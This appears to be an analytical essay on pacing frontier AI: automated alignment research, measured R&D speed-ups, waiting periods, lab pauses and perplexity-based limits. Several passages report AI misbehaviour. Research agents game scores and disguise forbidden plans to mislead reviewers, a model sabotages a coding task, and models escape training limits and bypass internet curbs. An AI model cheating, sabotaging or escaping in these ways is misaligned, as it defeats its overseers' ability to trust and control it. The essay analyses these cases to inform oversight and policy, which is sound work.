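A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.3 of a gap of 0.4, or 75 per cent. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not do well by neglecting a benchmark. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

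According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods did better than no training in almost every audit with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents changed how the models behave and didn't just train them to pass the tests.

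The improvement did not generalise when agents worked against only one benchmark, so their success depended on having several good tests of each failure, which the researchers had chosen and validated beforehand.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

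On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' methods averaged 20 per cent. These figures compare the agents' best methods with typical human ones. Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20 per cent ahead of the best human proposal.

The agents also had a large advantage, because people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well the method works. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. This is probably due more to the difficulty of getting a training method right without trying it than to the researchers' ability. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They propose that people build the tests, agents search for methods,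 and people then refine the best ones.

Human direction did not seem to help the agents, which did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own. An agent also costs only about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training hardware, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day.

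### Training a stronger model than the researcher

A lab that wants to use AI to help safety research keep pace with capabilities will eventually need a model to help align its own successor. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8, taken from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best needed only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

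This is impressive for two and a half days' work, but the result is weaker than it looks from the two percentages. Sonnet was working to raise its Petri score, so Petri was no longer the independent check it had been in the main experiments. The two models were also close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a two-point lead is less than two months of progress.

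Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because training OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra to persist through obstacles may have made it less likely to stay within limits. If later training undoes a correction, producing it in 60 hours saves much less time.

They also acknowledge that public benchmarks only approximate misbehaviour in real use, that the capability check covered only three kinds of skill, and that researchers at frontier labs might have produced better ideas with more time. The agents also have nothing to test their fixes against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The study's first title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made a broader claim than its present one, which covers only "well-characterized" failures.

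### How much AI speeds up capability research

Faster safety research closes the gap only if capability research does not speed up just as much. The most thorough measurement of how much capability research has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main result, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

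METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers that figure uncertain. The estimated size of the acceleration also depends on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. The benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate progress on harder work.

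Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them. Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing ways to speed up progress would shorten everyone's timelines. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

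Anthropic's employees report far larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives these estimates little weight, with good reason. In its 2025 trial, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, experienced programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20 per cent when it had added 19 per cent. The trial used much weaker models, but it shows how wrong people can be about their own speed.

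Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, it would be compatible with a doubling overall. Suppose AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The total speed-up is then

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.

When AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest soon takes up most of the time. A commenter discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where half of the work is not coding and cannot go faster. Even instant coding would then at most double the output. The same limit applies to safety research.

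Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Its index runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction, with human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, and that no area had reached AL5. Like OpenAI's research-intern claim, the index describes what AI can do and doesn't measure how fast research moves. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without shortening a project that is held up by something else.

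### Why Anthropic and METR gave different figures

METR's doubling seems to conflict with Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. A doubling matters to Anthropic because the company has set a threshold there. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

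| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's safety report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores, November | 1.9 |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2, but possibly 1.3 or 3 |

Much of the difference comes from which models each estimate includes. The August report covered Anthropic's models as of mid-July, and METR's figure is for October. METR also included new models that Anthropic had not released. According to Infobae, this is why METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5.

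It also matters whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone produces a speed-up of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If only AI's part counts, METR's benchmark figure would still fall short of Anthropic's threshold. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

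The numbers are therefore fairly easy to reconcile, but Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in its private analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the August report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish has since said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a separate analysis by Anthropic.

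### Whether the speed-up will feed itself

Faster research can keep speeding itself up only if further progress doesn't get harder too quickly. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research f times as fast, and the next doubling takes r times as much research as the last. The next doubling then takes r/f times as long. If f is larger than r, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If f is smaller, progress slows unless the lab adds people or computing power.

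METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. It isn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Employees also told METR that AI mostly assists people and does little research entirely on its own. The evidence shows that AI has sped up research once, but it doesn't yet show that f will stay above r.

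Chen and colleagues are rather pessimistic about using AI to speed up safety research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and could be tested quickly. But some of the more dangerous failures may appear only when a model works for days, so each idea would need many long runs. As the easy failures get fixed, safety research may therefore slow down relative to capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

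Labs can partly offset this by giving safety research more resources. Business Today reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research during one week in July 2026 went to safety. The share was about 12 per cent for the research that AI carried out, which suggests that Anthropic's safety work relies on AI at least as heavily as its other research. Anthropic considers both figures conservative and notes that some safety work needs more thought than computing power. Even so, there seems to be plenty of room to move AI labour from capability to safety.

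### Which parts of a learning round AI can shorten

AI is already useful for finding failures, because it can read far more records than people can. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. Another system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. That number is manageable, but if the number of agents grows tenfold and the rate of high-priority cases stays the same, people will have about 500 to judge each week.

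AI can do little to speed up research on failures that appear only weeks into a project. Running many copies of a model makes rare failures easier to catch, but each copy still takes weeks to reach the slow ones. Simulating the late stages of a project might help, if the model doesn't recognise the simulation as a test.

The evidence that AI can speed up safety research is strongest for correction. In the four-month round estimated earlier, OpenAI's repair of its long-running model took about six weeks. If agents could do such a repair in 60 hours, the round would shrink to a little over two and a half months. This would be worthwhile, but most of the round would remain because the lab would still have to wait for a later model and test it. Faster capability research may bring the later model sooner, but also makes it more different from the one the lab corrected.

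People also need time to understand a correction. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study produced 1,601 methods. Reading each for half an hour would take one person about 20 working weeks, but a lab can study only the few that worked best, with help from the short papers the agents wrote beforehand. However, a lab that knows only that a method raised the scores has little basis for predicting whether it will work on a very different model.

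Writing new tests is probably the hardest step to hand over to AI. The agents needed good benchmarks, and models failed at designing evaluations in METR's November tests. Unless models improve at this, people will still have to write the tests, while AI shortens the steps that follow. Writing tests therefore belongs to h in the earlier formula, the part of each round that doesn't speed up with research.

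### Trusting safety research by a model that may be misaligned

A lab that uses AI to do its safety research relies on a model whose alignment is uncertain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways this could fail. The model could deliberately sabotage the research. People and AI could fail to find a solution and know they have failed. Or the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices, leaving the lab confident in an unsafe model.

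Bowkis and colleagues focus on unnoticed errors because a model can make them without having bad aims. Much of alignment research calls for judgement that is hard to check, such as deciding whether a set of tests covers the dangers that matter. A model that has learned to produce work people approve of may make persuasive mistakes. Adding more AI reviewers might not help. If five reviewers each miss a fifth of errors, about one error in 3,000 will get past all of them when their misses are independent, but one in five will when they all miss the same errors.

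One reply is to use AI only where the lab can check the result without trusting the AI that produced it. Chen and colleagues chose their problem partly for this reason. A hidden benchmark gives the same score whether or not the agent is honest, provided the agent can't access it. This is a good approach for well-understood failures, but it doesn't cover failures that nobody has learned to measure, or a trained model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

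Labs can also treat an AI doing research as untrustworthy and monitor it closely. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Some agents disguised a forbidden plan to mislead the reviewer, but none of those methods reached the top three. The cheating was fairly easy to find because it still tended to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning. Anthropic warns that this might not hold for future models, and the reasoning of OpenAI's models already reveals less.

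Monitoring works better against forbidden actions than against bad research. A monitor with the full record almost always caught GPT-6 Astra's sabotage of a coding task, but a model could do harm by never suggesting the most revealing experiment. Chen and colleagues propose testing monitors against models that researchers have set up to misbehave. This would at least show which kinds of sabotage a lab can detect.

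A more ambitious reply is that the first AI researcher only needs to be trustworthy enough to help align a slightly stronger one, which then helps with the next. People never have to align a vastly superior model directly. The experiment with Sonnet and Opus is an early example of one such step. But an error that nobody notices can pass down the chain. If each step had an independent 95 per cent chance of going well, all ten steps in a ten-step chain would go well only about 60 per cent of the time. Careful human checks between steps would improve those odds, but would use up some of the time that AI had saved.

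Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that using AI to speed up safety research can work on the forecast schedule. He does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with the companies' "nebulous plans" for this approach. Superintelligence is a much higher bar than an automated researcher working under supervision, so the labs could reach the March 2028 target safely and Lifland could still be right. But the automated researcher is meant to speed up the work that leads to superintelligence, so a lab that reaches the target safely may have little time to prepare for superintelligence.

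## Waiting periods, pauses and capability limits

If AI cannot speed up safety research enough, the labs can still slow down the research that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls this *pacing* and defines it as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AIs above a given level of capability. As Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, people could keep using today's models even if labs stopped building stronger ones tomorrow.

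Slowing down can postpone critical capability, which lengthens T and leaves room for more learning rounds. It can also give a lab more time to study each new model before using it to build the next. A measure may achieve much more of one than the other. For example, a lab that studied each of ten models for an extra two weeks would gain twenty weeks of observation, even if critical capability arrived only a month later.

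### Anthropic's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend this waiting period substantially.

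Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait than Amodei recommends, as an experiment. When it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will keep that model out of capability research for 14 days, while the research continues with older models. The new model can do security, alignment and safety work during the wait once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* treats the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of the pressure labs face from investors.

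Because research continues, each wait costs less time than it lasts. Suppose a new model makes research s times as fast as its predecessor did, and the lab waits w days before using it. Compared with a lab that used the model at once, it works at the old speed for w days and then has to make up the difference at the new speed. The time it loses is

w × (1 − 1/s).

If the new model makes research 25 per cent faster, a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days and a 14-day wait by about three. If it doubles the speed, the same waits delay research by 30 days and seven. So a waiting period has little effect while each model is only slightly more useful to researchers than the last, and a good deal more once models greatly speed up the research that produces their successors. This fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which absorbs some of the neutrons that keep a nuclear reaction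 going. Häggström's figure of 84 extra days from six waits is therefore an upper limit, because it would require all capability research to stop during each wait. He is unimpressed even by that figure, and compares the offer to driving at 85 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The wait's larger benefit is observation time. Anthropic finished its last three unreleased models about five or six weeks apart. At that rate, a 14-day wait would give safety researchers exclusive use of each new model for at least a third of the time before the next one arrived. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be longer than the interval between models, so safety researchers could use the newest model while capability researchers would always be at least one model behind, and often two. This would give safety research an advantage, since it otherwise gets the same tools as capability research at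 the same time.

Two weeks is about long enough for one full run of METR's test suite, but too short for a repair like the one OpenAI made to its long-running model. That repair took perhaps six weeks, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would have covered it.

To check that a lab is keeping to its waiting period, an outsider would need records of who used the model and for what. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so METR might be able to do this. It's harder to settle which models need a waiting period, because a lab that improves its model in many small steps could argue that no single step made it significantly more capable.

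### The delayed pretraining run

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safeguards were not good enough by January. Reuters reports that the company had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

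Anthropic used the time mostly for security and monitoring. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also improving its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data. It has begun assessing major changes to its training methods before adopting them, to see whether they would make models harder to monitor. These assessments could be the most useful of the measures in the long run, because OpenAI's recent models have become much harder to monitor.

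Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But only the pretraining run stopped, so researchers could keep improving their methods, and a run starting in January can use whatever they discovered in the meantime. The delay should therefore postpone critical capability by much less than six weeks.

### Modelled delays

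Lifland estimated how much time these measures would gain, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over research. The first milestone in the table is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which could fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
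|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland gives only one estimate for the six-week pretraining delay, which is that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. All these figures are medians of very wide distributions. He assumed that the longer waiting period begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, not just major releases. He calls this generous, since a real rule might start later and exempt small upgrades. He likewise assumed that Anthropic would keep its 14-day wait while AI takes over AI research.

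Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model with superintelligence as the milestone. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the lab has to wait again for each new AI model. But it's much shorter than all the waits combined, because research continues with an AI model only slightly weaker than the new one. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same forecasting model and would share its mistakes.

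If each learning round takes four months, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would add about half a round before AI research is fully automated, and about one round before white-collar work is automated. The 14-day wait would add about an eighth of a round before AI research is fully automated. The pretraining delay would add almost nothing.

Amodei argued in his September essay on pacing that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. If the relation between their two results stayed roughly linear, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months for each model. That is more than twice as long as the initial waits Amodei suggests, though the agency in his proposed law could impose it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

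### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has stopped work on its strongest models twice in 2026, both times after a model escaped its limits. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the August pause, when OpenAI also moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Rodriguez says OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests, and calls the decision expensive and admirable.

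The September pause was broader. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as stopping "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. A pause like this postpones critical capability and gives engineers time to build better barriers. But because it stops evaluation as well as training, the lab can learn little about its paused models and gains almost no observation time.

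Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It is unclear how long the pause lasted. Webtekno could not establish at the end of November whether it was over (*OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by then, with new test results, so it must have resumed at least some evaluation. Outsiders have to infer this from a product launch, which shows how little they can check. OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it was safe to continue.

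Both pauses also began only after something had gone wrong. Pausing after a failure is sensible when a lab can recover from it, but above critical capability the pause may come too late. Anthropic's pretraining delay is smaller, but it does not require a failure first.

### Safety cases and limits on research computing

A lab could also slow down by refusing to start certain training runs until it has made a *safety case*, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in a particular use. Before a large reinforcement learning run, the lab might have to show that the model could not escape its training environment, or that monitors would catch it in time. Requiring a safety case before training makes sense because a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. The escape that prompted OpenAI's September pause, for example, happened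 during training.

Amodei proposes something close to this. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block the training or use if the risk was unacceptable. Smaller training runs and safety work could continue. The length of the delay would depend entirely on the evidence. A convincing case would delay the lab only for the weeks it took to write and review, but a lab that could not make one would have to wait indefinitely.

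The weakness of a safety case is that somebody has to judge whether it is convincing. A case built on GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests, for example, would face the same doubts Apollo raised about its own results. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment, but he would still rather have a government with the power to block training than companies that weigh their own risks.

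Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap needs no triggering event and no agreement on how dangerous a model is. Companies would have to stop capability research beyond the limit but could keep serving customers with their existing models. An inspector would have to count chips and see what they were running, which seems much easier than judging a model's aims. But if the cap exempted safety research, the inspector would also have to distinguish it from capability research, and companies would have a reason to label capability research as safety research.

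A cap also weakens as methods improve. If a lab learns to get the same result with half the computing power, a fixed cap allows it twice as many useful experiments. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, makes this objection in a comment that Zvi quotes. Efficiency gains seem to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, and a limit on computing alone would not restrict them. The regulator could lower the cap each year, but would first have to estimate how much more efficient research had become.

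### What log-perplexity measures

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limiting models' capabilities, as measured by how well they predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, he argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that later stages, such as reinforcement learning, mainly help the model use it. If he is right, the best measure of progress is how well a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word).

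To measure this, a developer runs the model over text it has not seen in training and records the probability, q, that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over n tokens, the *log-perplexity* is

L = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) / n,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Perplexity itself is e^L. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0. Suppose a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. Its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen at random among four equally likely tokens each time.

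OpenAI's scores come from its private codebase. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the scores fell. The typical probability in the table is e^−L, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. This assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
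|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully in a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | New abilities, of a kind OpenAI can't predict |

The differences look tiny because they are averaged over all the tokens in a program. Most tokens, such as the bracket that closes an expression, are easy to predict, and even weak models get them right. Further gains have to come from the difficult tokens, where the model must work out what the program is for.

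The top of the expected window is 0.06 below 0.76, a smaller drop than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki expects important new abilities in that window but does not know what they will be, and he warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Nobody foresaw the earlier abilities either. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began to get answers to long-standing questions one after another.

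Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research "as soon as 2027". Simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years, so a model good enough to find them might produce many advances in pretraining at once. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026 than before. The company attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only part to automation. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with pretraining if it advances as fast as it could. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests and current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable.

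### The proposed limit

Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity, used along with other measurements, that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. After such an advance, developers could pass the first limit and agree on another. Altman backed the idea. In an essay of 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed making monitoring the main test for passing the first limit, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

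The proposed limit doesn't yet have a number. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Webtekno adds that Altman and Brockman suggest no way to enforce the limit, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because they come from private code.

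Perplexity still has some practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can measure it throughout a pretraining run and stop before the model crosses the threshold. Evaluation awareness also seems less of a problem than for alignment tests, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting well. Developers that cooperate can also compare scores. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

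Microsoft could make this comparison because it uses the same *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a long word, giving each a total score of 3, but one processes the word as a single token and the other as three. Their scores per token are then 3 and 1. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead would remove this difference. A lab whose training data resemble the test would still have an advantage, so labs would also have to agree on what text to use.

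Pachocki acknowledges this problem and several others, including that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a better score also need not mean more correct answers. Suppose a model answers nine of ten yes-or-no questions correctly with 99 per cent confidence, but gives the right answer to the tenth a probability of only 0.01 per cent. Its log-perplexity is 0.93. A less confident model that gets eight right and two wrong, always with 60 per cent confidence, has a lower, and therefore better, log-perplexity of 0.59.

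Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, which is above zero because even a perfect model couldn't predict everything a programmer will type next. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that near this floor, smaller gains in perplexity "will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence". If the floor were 0.60, a model that went from 0.76 to 0.68 would have removed half of its avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only 17 per cent. Developers would be choosing a limit without knowing which floor is closer to the true one.

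### Progress that a perplexity limit would miss

The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that models can become far more capable without any change in perplexity. Chain-of-thought reasoning is the main example. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around the scale of pretraining could miss gains from reasoning. Since OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly three years of progress in reasoning.

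Ivanov measured this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026 and fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to the base model's log-perplexity and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52 per cent, with an interval of 35 to 75) would have continued without better base models.

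Ivanov concludes that a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve their base models would put more effort into everything else. He is unsure whether the result holds for the private models of frontier labs. He got nearly the same result whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which answers one objection to OpenAI's figures, that recent models look better because their developers trained them on more code.

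Halving the pace would still gain far more time than a waiting period. If critical capability is four doublings away and each takes four months, halving the pace turns 16 months into 32 and allows eight learning rounds instead of four. At the two ends of Ivanov's interval, the gain would be about 5 and 30 months. These figures assume that the limit takes effect at once and that every lab observes it, and neither seems likely soon. A lab might also cheat by making a strong model look weak. Ivanov notes that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinitely bad perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable, and there may be subtler methods.

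Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. A limit of 0.70 could therefore be too strict or far too lax. That is a good reason not to treat any particular number as safe. If nobody can predict which abilities the next step will bring, it is also a reason to want better monitoring before taking it, as Pachocki proposes.

### Competition between labs

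Every week that a lab holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez argues that this is why no lab wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer. OpenAI accounted for this competition in its own rules in 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter that described the same pressure on companies and countries. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but, as Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it did not call for a slowdown now.

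A shared pause would avoid the problem, since nobody would fall behind. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails an agreed set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop certain research and notify the others, who would stop related work too. They would resume only after putting safeguards in place and meeting agreed safety thresholds. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, though agreement was expected to be difficult. Amodei thinks voluntary commitments are not enough, because one company that ignored them could put the public at risk even if all the others complied, which is a strong argument for a law.

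Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed rules for managing dangerous capabilities, that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

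There is a reasonable case for the change. If the more careful lab pauses alone while others are level with it, the frontier advances almost as fast and that lab has less influence over it. But leading American labs are often only a few months apart, so the condition may excuse Anthropic from pausing just when the race is closest. The pretraining delay shows that Anthropic will still slow down by choice. But investors have less reason to expect this, since Anthropic stated in the filing for its November share sale that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

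### China and the US government

The usual objection to slowing down in the United States is that China would catch up. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. The modelled delay from a 14-day wait is small by comparison, but a 60-to-90-day wait delays the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, which could use up from under a third to most of the American lead. The objection is therefore weak against what Anthropic has done so far, stronger against Amodei's proposed law, and very strong against slowing down alone for the years that Lifland thinks necessary.

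Lifland accepts this and concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American labs would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint system of regulation with China as the linchpin of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's longer proposal.

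Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise governments on AI risk and have interviewed arms-control negotiators, think a treaty is unrealistic. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris points out that the US Senate would have to ratify it and that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown does not yet exist. He expects Trump and Xi to deal with each other directly, but only after an AI disaster that kills many people. If he is right, work on verification is urgent even if a treaty is unlikely, because the leaders would need a way to check compliance with a sudden agreement.

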